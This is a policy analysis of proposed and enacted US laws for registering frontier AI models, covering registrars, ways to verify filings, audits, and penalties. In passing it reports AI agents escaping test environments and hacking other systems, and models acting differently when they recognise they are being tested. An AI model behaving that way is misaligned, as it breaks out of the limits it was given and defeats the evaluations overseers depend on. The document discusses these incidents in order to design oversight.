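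The Under Secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. A company must also have trained a model above 10^26 operations before its spending counts. Birch could therefore spend $20 billion on AI, keep every model at 8 × 10^25 operations and stay outside the Act indefinitely. The bill directs the Under Secretary to consider gains in algorithmic efficiency, but those gains are a reason to lower the compute threshold, which the bill doesn't allow.

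As in New York, the other reports would be more informative than the register, and the office could use them to compile an unofficial list of models. The definition of a critical safety incident is wider than New York's because it includes loss of control and any theft of a frontier model's weights, even if no one is hurt. Alder would have 72 hours to report the theft of Kestrel's weights. The Under Secretary would also receive quarterly summaries of internal risk, as New York will, and unredacted copies of the transparency reports that developers publish in redacted form.

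### The Warner bill's register of models

Senator Mark Warner's bill, S. 5061, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would have NIST keep a register of the models themselves. A provider would have to register each frontier model before putting it into interstate or foreign commerce, but could contest the need to register. NIST would also write a procedure for removing models from the register. A model that a company used only internally would apparently not have to be registered.

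The bill defines a frontier model as one that performs, or could be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health. It sets no compute threshold, so the definition could include Birch's efficient models and small specialised ones. An Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within NIST would develop the tests for what counts as a high level. Its members would include people chosen by several agencies, independent experts and experts from AI companies, and they would need top-secret clearances.

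The timetable is a problem because NIST would have to open the register within 90 days of enactment, but the board would not have to hold its first meeting until day 120. In the month or more between, Alder might have to decide whether Kestrel is a frontier model before anyone had started writing the test.

The bill also leaves unclear whether the registry itself would be public. It calls for "a registry of frontier models that are available to the public". King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes this as a public registry, but the phrase may mean only that the models are public. The bill does not list the facts a provider must file or set a specific fine for failing to register.

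The heavier penalty is for breaching a different duty. A provider would have to give the NSA's AI security centre access to the model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The penalty for a violation would be at least $100,000 for each day the model was available without the security guidance that follows testing, after a notice and seven days to fix the violation. The NSA could not refuse permission for the release, and the provider could ignore its guidance. But the bill sets no deadline for the NSA to finish, as King & Spalding point out, so a provider that missed the 21 days might keep paying while it waited for the guidance.

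### Bills and plans for review, testing and shutdown

Other federal proposals deal mainly with what happens to a dangerous model. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 18 September, would give the NSA full access to powerful models before release, according to Mills. The NSA would check whether they could assist cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The mandatory review Mills describes would give the NSA a good deal of information about each model but would not produce a list for anyone else.

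In September, Senate negotiators were considering something closer to a general safety law, with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This would be easier if the secretary already knew who the developers were, but a duty of care does not by itself require them to register.

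On 7 October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles for governing frontier AI in *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026) reports that they include mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers. *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (Roll Call, 2026) emphasises the role of government testing. The principles are for a future bill and do not create a registrar or a duty to file.

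### Licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would require much more than registration from the richest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that the Under Secretary licenses to judge whether the developer's safety measures are adequate. To get a licence, the organisation must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval.

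Suppose Alder is in this group. The verifier can see Alder's unredacted records and talk to its staff, and must report at least every six months. It sends each report to Alder and the Under Secretary at the same time, so Alder cannot have it softened before the government sees it. Alder then has 14 days to explain what it will fix, and the verifier has another week to judge whether that is enough. Alder must send the government its response and the verifier's opinion within 30 days of receiving the report. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

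Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, likes the arrangement because it does not fix one method of testing in law, so verifiers can compete and improve their methods. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes".

The bill would make a licensed verifier immune from almost every lawsuit over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. The one exception is for death or serious injury from wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The main sanction would be losing the licence, but a verifier would keep it if it had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The immunity may persuade firms to enter a market where one mistake could otherwise bankrupt them. However, the developer would still choose and hire its own verifier, which creates a conflict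 of interest. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that issued mortgage securities paid the agencies to rate them. The bill would require the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest, and Congress's audit office to report every year on the verifiers' independence.

The standard that verifiers apply is harder to defend. Under it, safety measures are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose Kestrel's benefits are worth $50 billion and it has a 1% chance of contributing to a pandemic that kills a million people. At $13 million per life, close to the figure that American transport regulators use, the expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000,000 × $13 million = $130 billion, and Kestrel fails. If the chance is 0.3%, the loss is $39 billion and Kestrel passes. Verifiers cannot tell a 1% chance from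 a 0.3% chance with the tests available now.

### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even if only the developer's own staff use it. The secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but would not need the registrar's agreement.

Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on Alder on 1 March. Alder has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and if it asks on the last day, the secretary must decide by 10 April. The provisional order expires no later than 15 April, so the secretary has five days to issue a final order before losing the chance. A final order issued on 10 April would run until 9 July, and the secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review the provisional order until the secretary issued a final one,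 so Kestrel could be off the market for 45 days before a judge considered the facts.

The secretary would have to give written reasons, share the evidence and notify Congress within three days, which is more process than Anthropic had in June. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones could bring up to ten years in prison.

Under the bill, the federal government can restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. That seems designed to prevent another Fable letter, but it might not. The Commerce Department could argue that it based a future export control on the danger of foreign access, and that catastrophic risk was not a substantial part of its reasoning. A court would have to decide whether to accept that argument.

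### Comparing the candidates

The proposals disagree about which agency should be in charge because each agency has only some of what a registrar of frontier models needs.

| Candidate | Relevant expertise | Independence | Access to classified information | Enforcement power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, including CAISI | Measurement, standards and model testing | Under the commerce secretary | Some, through work with security agencies | Almost none over AI companies |
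| BIS | Export controls, chips, industry surveys | Under the commerce secretary | Yes | Strong: licences, investigators and penalties |
| Energy Department | Nuclear and biological science, supercomputing | Cabinet department that also promotes AI research | Extensive | Little over AI companies |
| Homeland Security | Cybersecurity and infrastructure | Cabinet department with many other aims | Yes | Some, but not designed for model developers |
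| New agency | Has to be built | Depends on the statute | Has to be arranged | Whatever Congress grants |
| State financial regulator | Examinations, cybersecurity rules, ownership checks | Under the governor | Little | Strong within the state |
| Industry-funded body | Close contact with the companies' engineers | Weakest without a strong supervisor | Only by agreement | Over its members |

BIS wrote the 2024 rule, knows who buys advanced chips and has its own investigators, so it is better qualified than it may seem. But its main task is to control exports, and after the Fable letter, developers might reasonably fear that it would use any filing as grounds for an export restriction.

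The Energy Department's laboratories can handle nuclear secrets and test dangerous capabilities that most civilian offices could not. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would have the department run a mandatory, partly classified evaluation programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. But the department also works with AI companies on research, which would conflict with regulating them. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because of a similar conflict between promoting nuclear power and regulating it.

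The Department of Homeland Security includes the civilian agency that defends computer networks, so it is a natural place to send warnings. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the department order emergency action against dangerous systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). To do so, the department would need a current emergency contact for each developer, but it could get one from a registrar in another agency.

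A new office could have a single purpose. In 2024 a group of senators proposed an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to deal with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Sen. Maggie Hassan's office. The bill's text covers advanced chips and rented computing as well as models, which would help the office notice a large training run that nobody had registered. But a new office would be slow to start, because it must hire staff and build secure systems before it can read sensitive filings. It also might not be independent. Congress can create a commission whose members serve fixed terms, but in 2025 President Trump dismissed several officials with such terms.

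New York chose its Department of Financial Services, an existing regulator that knows how to examine companies, charge them for the cost and penalise them. Since 2017 the department has required banks and insurers to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. This experience does not prepare its staff to judge a virology test, and a state office cannot expect regular access to classified threat reports, but these limits matter very little for a register of names, owners and contacts.

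The best registrar depends on what the register contains. A competent licensing office can keep a list of companies, but a register that includes the results of dangerous-capability tests needs secure systems and staff who can interpret them, which makes a federal agency much more attractive.

### Should a standards institute become a regulator?

CAISI has the strongest claim on expertise. Its voluntary testing agreements with developers focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, and NIST writes the guidance on measurement. If the same institute kept the register, staff who saw that Alder and Birch had interpreted a field differently could rewrite the instructions. However, CAISI's position is not secure, because the Commerce Department set it up without a specific statute. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper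 and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill* describes a proposal to authorise it by statute to develop voluntary standards.

The first argument against using NIST is that it could weaken those voluntary agreements. Companies can talk fairly freely to an institute that cannot punish them. If an engineer's remark about a failed safeguard could lead to a fine, Alder would send a lawyer to the meeting and the engineer would say less. Companies in other industries, such as battery makers, might also hesitate to share problems with NIST, because it would be hard to convince them that only the AI staff had become regulators.

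This objection has limits, because the present agreements have had gaps too. The Congressional Research Service notes that earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency, and that some frontier companies had no agreement at all. NIST also already has some compulsory powers. A 2002 law lets it enter sites and subpoena evidence after a building collapses, but bars it from assigning blame. It investigates and recommends changes to building codes, which others enforce.

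NIST publishes specifications for petrol pumps and shop scales, and state inspectors check the machines. For an AI register, NIST could similarly define how to count compute and report an evaluation, while another office follows up on missing filings.

The House sponsors moved in roughly that direction. Their June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would have had CAISI license the verification organisations, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The July bill gives that job to the new Under Secretary. Warner would keep the register at NIST but leave enforcement to the attorney general. NIST would still decide disputes about whether a model has to register, so developers would have a reason to treat it as a regulator even if it never imposed a fine.

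It is probably better to separate keeping the register from maintaining the definitions, provided the staff can exchange information easily. The Under Secretary's office would keep the register and NIST would maintain the definitions. Both would belong to the same department, so the separation would protect candour better than it would protect either office from political pressure.

### An industry body on the model of FINRA

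Leading AI companies have proposed a self-regulatory organisation like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with them, according to King & Spalding. FINRA is a private body that American stockbroking firms must join and fund. It writes rules, examines members and punishes violations under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency.

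FINRA also runs a register. Firms and individual brokers file through its database, and investors can look up a broker's employment and disciplinary record. A similar body for AI could hire engineers without waiting for Congress to approve a budget and could change its registration forms quickly.

There are thousands of brokers but only a handful of frontier developers. If fifteen companies financed the body and two of them paid half its costs, the body would find it hard to discipline either of them. Companies could also write rules that they already meet but a newcomer does not. A federal supervisor could reject such rules only if it had staff who understood them.

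A private registrar also faces a constitutional limit. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a member before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. If companies needed to be on a private register to operate, the same reasoning would probably require a government official to review any removal before it took effect.

### Would a federal law replace the state registers?

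No federal statute yet overrides the New York, California and Illinois frontier laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold federal funds from some states. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so the states can still enforce theirs unless a court or Congress stops them.

Several congressional drafts would override state laws. The June House draft would have done so for three years, according to Nextgov, and the Senate negotiators' September draft also included an override, according to Stan. The FRONTIER Act's override has no expiry date but is limited to transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws.

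The Act may not end New York's register. The text bars "new substantive obligations" and mentions state registration requirements, but only where they relate to reducing catastrophic risk. New York could argue that its law is not new and that a list of owners has little to do with safety measures. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the RAISE Act as a target, so a judge who consulted it would probably find the sponsors' intention clear.

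The timetable also leaves a gap. The federal duty to register would begin a year after enactment, but the preemption clause in the U.S. House of Representatives text has no delayed start. If the clause did override New York's register, developers could go a year without having to register with anyone. Incident reporting could lapse for up to six months, the time allowed for setting up the federal system. Congress could prevent both lapses by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement begins.

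Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, makes a practical case for a federal AI statute that overrides state rules, calling a regulatory patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". Registering with several offices adds little work, because Alder can send almost the same names and addresses to each. The work would grow if states demanded different tests of the same model.

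Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked senators in September for a federal minimum that states could exceed. They feared that Congress would replace strong state laws with weaker national ones. The FRONTIER Act offers a partial compromise. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal incident and risk reports and could sue over violations, but they could not add a field to the federal register if it proved inadequate.

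By 20 September none of the comprehensive bills had reached a vote of the full House or Senate, according to Mills. Any that do not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. New York's duty to register begins on 1 January 2027, so it will take effect unless Congress acts in the few weeks left.

### The powers a registrar needs in law

A statute can name the right agency and still leave it unable to keep a useful register. The two bills that create one cover the necessary powers very unevenly:

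| Power | FRONTIER Act | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Define the fields | Under Secretary sets the form, but the statute lists the contents | NIST writes the rules |
| Demand information | Required reports and verification material; no general power to question companies | No specific power for NIST |
| Inspect | Mainly through licensed verifiers, at very large developers | NSA gets access to models and weights |
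| Update thresholds | Upwards only | Board revises the capability tests |
| Share data | Attorneys general of participating states receive incident and risk reports | No rules on sharing the register's entries |

The power to define fields lets the registrar keep up with changes in how companies train models. If developers begin using far more compute to generate synthetic data, the registrar should be able to add a field for it without waiting for Congress. The statute needs to grant this power clearly, because federal courts stopped deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law after *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). A sensible provision would list the basic fields, state the register's purposes, and let the registrar add any field that serves them after public consultation.

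The registrar must be able to demand information from unregistered companies as well as registered ones. Otherwise it can't ask an unregistered company whether it has trained a model above the threshold. The power should also cover cloud providers and chip suppliers, whose records can show who ran a large computing job. The 2023 order came closer to this than either bill because it applied to the owners of computing clusters.

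Companies must be able to object to a demand for records before complying. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city law that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because hotel owners had no chance to seek a neutral review first. An AI registrar could provide that chance by using a subpoena, a formal demand that the company can challenge before a judge. The same approach would work for most inspections. Officials could read training logs at Alder's offices and leave the originals there, which would provide better evidence than a written answer and put fewer secrets in a government database.

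The registrar should be able to raise or lower the thresholds. A legislature worried about giving an official too much discretion could set limits, for example by requiring 180 days' notice and allowing the registrar to lower the compute threshold no more than tenfold in a year. A tenfold reduction would be enough to keep covering models of the same capability if efficiency improved sixfold. A spending or revenue test would still exempt small companies.

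The power to share data needs the most careful drafting, because others who could use a filing may not keep it as safe as the registrar does. The law should name the agencies that can receive each kind of entry and require them to protect it to the registrar's standard. It should also let the registrar send a short warning immediately, before lawyers have agreed to release a full report.

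## How filings are checked and enforced

A registrar with the legal power to ask questions still needs a way to decide which answers to doubt. Suppose Alder's rival Birch files an entry for a model called Merlin, in a register that asks for technical facts as well as names. The entry contains four false statements, and no single check would catch them all. Birch leaves out an investor with a 6% stake. It reports training compute of 8 × 10^25 FLOP, although Merlin took 1.6 × 10^26. It reports that testers got past the safeguards in 2 of 40 sessions, when they did so in 12. It also says that its safety team approves every release, but the team stopped doing so in March.

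### Checks from a desk

Software can check a form for completeness in seconds. It would reject one with no emergency contact or with ownership stakes that add up to 130%, and it could use the formula that links compute to parameters and tokens to check that those figures agree. These checks catch careless companies much more often than dishonest ones. Birch, for example, would pass if it had also halved its token count to match the false compute figure.

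Officials can also compare the filing with what the company has published. Investors often announce their deals, so an official might find the missing shareholder in an afternoon. Illinois, which will register large frontier developers from 1 January 2027 as New York does, plans to make such comparisons easier. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". A program could then flag every figure that differs from the filing, but it would miss any false figure that Birch had also published.

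Estimating Merlin's compute from outside is harder. The arithmetic is the same as for Kestrel's cluster, and 50,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, at 40% use for 90 days, give the correct figure of 1.6 × 10^26. But an outsider rarely knows the percentage of use or the length of the run. If use was between 25% and 50% and the run lasted between 60 and 100 days, the total could be from 6.5 × 10^25 to 2.2 × 10^26, a range that includes Birch's false figure.

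Such an estimate would expose a tenfold lie about compute, but a twofold discrepancy would only give officials a reason to ask questions. Kaplan has said that outsiders have typically overestimated the compute behind Claude models, which is another reason not to accuse a company on this evidence alone.

### Records from cloud providers

If Birch rented its chips, the provider's bills show how many it used and for how long. The registrar can use them to calculate the most computation Birch could have done. At full speed, 50,000 chips could perform at most 3.9 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. A company whose maximum is below 10^26 could not have crossed New York's threshold with those chips. Birch's maximum is well above the threshold, but Birch could reply that half the chips were serving customers or running failed experiments. The registrar would then need Birch's training logs.

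Billing records are most useful for finding a company that never filed. They don't cover developers that own their data centres, as some of the largest do. If a company splits a training run among several cloud providers, the registrar has to combine their records to notice it. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report certain large training runs. That rule would not have applied to a domestic company like Birch.

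### Employees who speak up

Whistleblowers can reveal test results that a company has hidden and that billing data will not show. An employee who attended Merlin's tests, for example, knows that the safeguards failed in 12 sessions. Whistleblowers are less likely to reveal a mistake that nobody inside the company has noticed, or a secret that only a few loyal people know.

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Yet late amendments narrowed which whistleblowers the law protects, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

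The Illinois bill defines a "covered employee" as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. At Birch, that would include the safety tester but might not include the engineer who keeps the training logs or the accountant who pays the cloud bill, either of whom could prove that the compute figure is false. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there must rely on the state's general labour law. A register needs to protect a wider group of employees than a law on safety incidents does, because the people who know that a filing is false may not work on safety.

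### Outside audits

Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. Large frontier developers must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later.

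Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of what the developer has published and any other material it reasonably needs. The developer may insist that the auditor read sensitive papers on the developer's premises and take no notes. In a report signed by the lead auditor, the auditor states whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

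This audit would probably catch Birch's false claim about release approvals, since the auditor can ask to see them. It might catch the false test result if the auditor compares the published summary with the session records. It could easily miss the other two false statements. In the Illinois General Assembly text, the audit covers the section on safety frameworks and transparency reports, while the registration statement, with its names and contacts, is in another section. Levi and colleagues describe the signed law's audit more broadly, as covering the developer's obligations under the Act.

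It is also hard to ensure that an auditor is independent when the company has the evidence. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), the inquiry used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. METR did the work with a model from the same family as the one in the attack. This doesn't show that METR's conclusion was wrong, but an auditor in that position can't easily continue if the company withdraws its support, and a model might miss the same things as the one it is helping to investigate.

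### "Trust but verify" in California

California chose disclosure first and is now trying to add verification. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) based its principles on "trust but verify", and SB 53 followed a few months later. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, examined how the state should implement the law.

One study describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may expose the public to serious harm. To address this, SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the evidence, which government bodies can then verify. The study identifies several decisions that will shape the results for years, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be and how officials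 should sort incoming information about incidents.

This account is more favourable than ARI's, but the two differ less than they seem to. Singer and colleagues accept that California still has to build verification, by strengthening its system for evaluating models and ensuring that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Several contributors to the study have since changed jobs. Cuéllar, who also co-wrote the 2023 registry proposal, is now at Anthropic, and another co-author works for the California office that receives incident reports.

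Two newer California laws deal with auditors. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved verification organisations, and a developer that uses one can cite the audit if it is later sued. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) points out that neither law requires a developer to have an audit. California could therefore have a complete register of auditors before it registers the companies they audit.

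On 18 November, eight days after the Carnegie study, California recommended going much further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. Hadfield was one of four outside experts who advised on the recommendations. The recommendations would make verification routine, but they need legislation.

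### The registrar's own tests

A registrar can check Merlin's safeguards by attacking them itself, without relying on Birch's records. If the true success rate is 30%, as in Birch's own test, there is only about a 1 in 10,000 chance that 40 new sessions by equally skilled testers would produce two or fewer successes. The registrar would have very strong grounds to question the filing. It would learn nothing from these sessions about who owns Birch, how much compute Birch used, or whether Birch has a second model it never handed over.

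The registrar also has to make sure that the version it tests is the one in use. Volkswagen installed software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution during it, and researchers found the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. Birch could give officials a Merlin with stricter safeguards than the one it sells. Officials could guard against that by buying access through an ordinary customer account without telling Birch. This would not help with an internal model, which customers cannot access. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, even if nobody intended them to.

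The European Commission can demand access to general-purpose models and evaluate them itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Next Web reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June. New York's DIGIT has no comparable power, so it would have to test models that are on sale or ask developers for access. Evaluation is the most expensive check because of the staff it needs, so a registrar would probably reserve it for models whose filings already look doubtful.

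### What happened with older registers

ClinicalTrials.gov, the American database of medical trials, is an example of a filing requirement with weak enforcement. Sponsors of covered trials must register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and file a summary of results within 12 months of the trial's primary completion, as *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* explains. Congress passed the law requiring this in 2007, but the FDA could not fine anyone for breaking it until a 2016 rule, according to *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*.

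*Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* looked at 300 trials of approved medicines that had finished or stopped early and whose results were due within 12 months. By July 2018, 204 had results in the database. The other 96 had none, typically almost three years after completion. Of the 204, 177 took 12 months or longer, so only 27 of the 300 were clearly on time. Some of the late sponsors may have had legal extensions.

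In a 2020 paper in *The Lancet*, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre studied 4,209 clinical trials whose sponsors were all legally required to report results. Sponsors reported results on time for 41% of the trials and at all for 64%. Sponsors with many trials did much better than those with few.

Reporting is worse where no law requires it. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020, about 90% of the universities' trials with results due had none on the site. American law required results from only four of those trials. Results that were posted took 981 days on average. The comparison suggests that a legal duty helps, though British universities differ from American drug companies in many other ways and may have published their results elsewhere.

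Frontier developers should do better than clinical trial sponsors on basic filings, because there are far fewer of them to check. ClinicalTrials.gov had more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, most of them outside the reporting duty, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. DIGIT may have fifteen developers, few enough for its staff to phone them all. But developers have the same temptation as trial sponsors to delay reporting a bad result, and DIGIT's staff can't ask about a test they don't know exists.

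The trial database handles that problem well because sponsors register a trial before they know how it will turn out, so anyone can see when results are missing. An AI register could ask developers to list their planned dangerous-capability tests before a training run ends and report the results later. If Birch listed a virology test in May and left it out of its September filing, an official would know to ask about it. Outside researchers could spot the omission only if the list of planned tests were public.

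The EU's chemicals register, REACH, is a better guide to the quality of filings. Companies submit a dossier of safety data on each substance, and the European Chemicals Agency issues a registration number once the dossier is complete. Until 2020, the agency only had to examine 5% of dossiers closely, so a poor one had a good chance of going unnoticed. German government scientists who screened nearly 2,000 dossiers for high-volume chemicals reported in 2015 that more than half failed to meet the requirements for at least one property. The EU has since raised the minimum to 20%.

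A registrar of frontier models could examine every filing each year, which would largely remove the sampling problem. The agency's other advantage is harder to reproduce. Chemical law lists the studies a dossier needs, so an official can identify any that are missing. No comparable list exists for frontier models, so an official might read Birch's whole filing without realising that it lacks the most important test.

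A register can fail even when it carries heavy penalties. Under the Corporate Transparency Act, American companies had to report their real owners to the Treasury's financial crimes bureau from January 2024. The Treasury expected about 32 million companies to file, and deliberate offenders risked fines of hundreds of dollars a day and two years in prison. Business groups sued, and courts suspended and revived the requirement several times. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, which by its own estimate left about 12,000 foreign companies that still had to file.

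Millions of small firms objected to that register, but a frontier register would cover only a handful of rich ones, so similar opposition is unlikely. It is more relevant that officials emptied most of the register by changing who had to file, without Congress repealing the statute. The FRONTIER Act's power to raise thresholds but not lower them would give a hostile administration a similar tool.

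### What New York can charge for a false or missing filing

New York has two sets of penalties. Under the section on registration, DIGIT can, after giving notice and holding a hearing, charge a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information, plus whatever the developer owes towards the office's costs. A developer that stayed off the register for a year would owe $365,000 in daily penalties. That is about 0.07% of annual revenue for the smallest company required to register, which has revenue just above $500 million.

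The penalty for Birch's missing shareholder might be even smaller. The New York State law sets a daily penalty for failing to correct false information but doesn't specify whether the days are counted from the false filing or from its discovery. If they are counted from discovery, Birch could wait until DIGIT noticed the omission, correct the entry that evening and owe almost nothing. The same subsection refers to anyone operating a "large frontier model", a term the law never defines, so Birch could also dispute whether the penalty applies to it.

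The larger penalties are in the section on violations. The attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. This covers four failures:

- not publishing or transmitting a compliant document that the law requires
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about following its safety framework
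- not reporting a critical safety incident
- not complying with its own framework

A developer that failed to file four quarterly summaries of internal risk could owe up to $10 million if a court treated each failure as a separate violation. A false risk statement isn't a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

It is unclear whether the attorney general can use these penalties against a company that doesn't register. A disclosure statement is arguably a document that the company must "transmit", and the New York State Senate text allows the daily penalty "in addition to any other penalty". A developer would answer that the legislature wrote a specific, smaller penalty for this failure. If the larger penalties do apply, ignoring the register could cost $1 million on top of the daily penalty. The attorney general might also be able to use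 a separate state law to ask a court to stop a business that keeps acting illegally, which would worry a developer much more than the fines.

Smaller frontier developers escape the larger penalties altogether, because the section on violations covers only large ones.

On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to bring these cases. The AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, or ASSET, will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and give technical help to other investigators in her office, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). It will also enforce laws on chatbots that respond to suicidal users, features that may harm children and intimate images made with AI. EconoTimes reported that the unit was hiring, six weeks before the law takes effect. The unit may well spend more time on complaints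 from parents and victims than on a missing address from Birch, and probably should.

### Penalties elsewhere

| Law or proposal | What it penalises | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| New York, registration | Not filing; not correcting false information | $1,000 a day |
| New York, other duties | Missing documents, false risk statements, unreported incidents, breaking one's own framework | $1 million, then $3 million |
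| Illinois | Includes missing documents, unreported incidents and having no audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Not registering, filing false information or not paying | $10,000 a day |
| EU AI Act | Breaches by providers of general-purpose models, including misleading answers and refusing access for an evaluation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

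A company with revenue of $20 billion could owe New York $1 million, or 0.005% of that revenue, for its first false statement about catastrophic risk. The EU could fine it $600 million. New York's daily penalty may still be enough for its present register, because filing three contacts and a list of owners costs a company less than paying the fine. But New York's penalties would be far too small for a register of capabilities. Birch might gain hundreds of millions of dollars by hiding a test result that would delay Merlin, while a one-in-ten risk of a $1 million penalty costs it $100,000 on average.

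McKernon and colleagues prefer fines based on turnover, with daily fines as an alternative. They would vary the fines with the severity and frequency of the violations. They cite Pfizer's $2.3 billion penalty in 2009, about 4.6% of its turnover, for promoting drugs for uses outside their registration. Meta's Irish company paid about 2% under European data protection law in 2023.

The EU may soon test its power to fine frontier developers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Because the companies reported the incidents themselves, the cases will show more about the EU's willingness to punish developers than about its ability to detect incidents. They could also make other developers less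 candid, unless the Commission treats companies that report incidents more leniently than companies that hide them.

### Making buyers use only registered models

In their 2024 proposal, McKernon and colleagues aimed mainly to remove the market for unregistered models, with fines as a secondary tool. Businesses that use a qualifying model would have to verify its registration or be fined. They compare this with banks, which must identify their customers, and with pharmacies, which must check that a licensed practitioner wrote a prescription. The duty would start 6 to 12 months after the register opened, to give buyers time to learn about it.

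The rule helps a registrar with few investigators because it gives thousands of other people a reason to check. A phone maker that risks a fine based on its own turnover will ask Birch for proof before it puts Merlin in a handset, and Birch will lose the sale if it has none. McKernon and colleagues expect the rule to work best between businesses and see little point in prosecuting members of the public. New York's law has no such rule.

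Buyers can check only that an entry exists. The phone maker wouldn't catch any of Birch's four false statements, because Merlin is on the register and the phone maker can't see the confidential fields. The rule also wouldn't cover a model that Birch uses only internally, because that model has no buyers.

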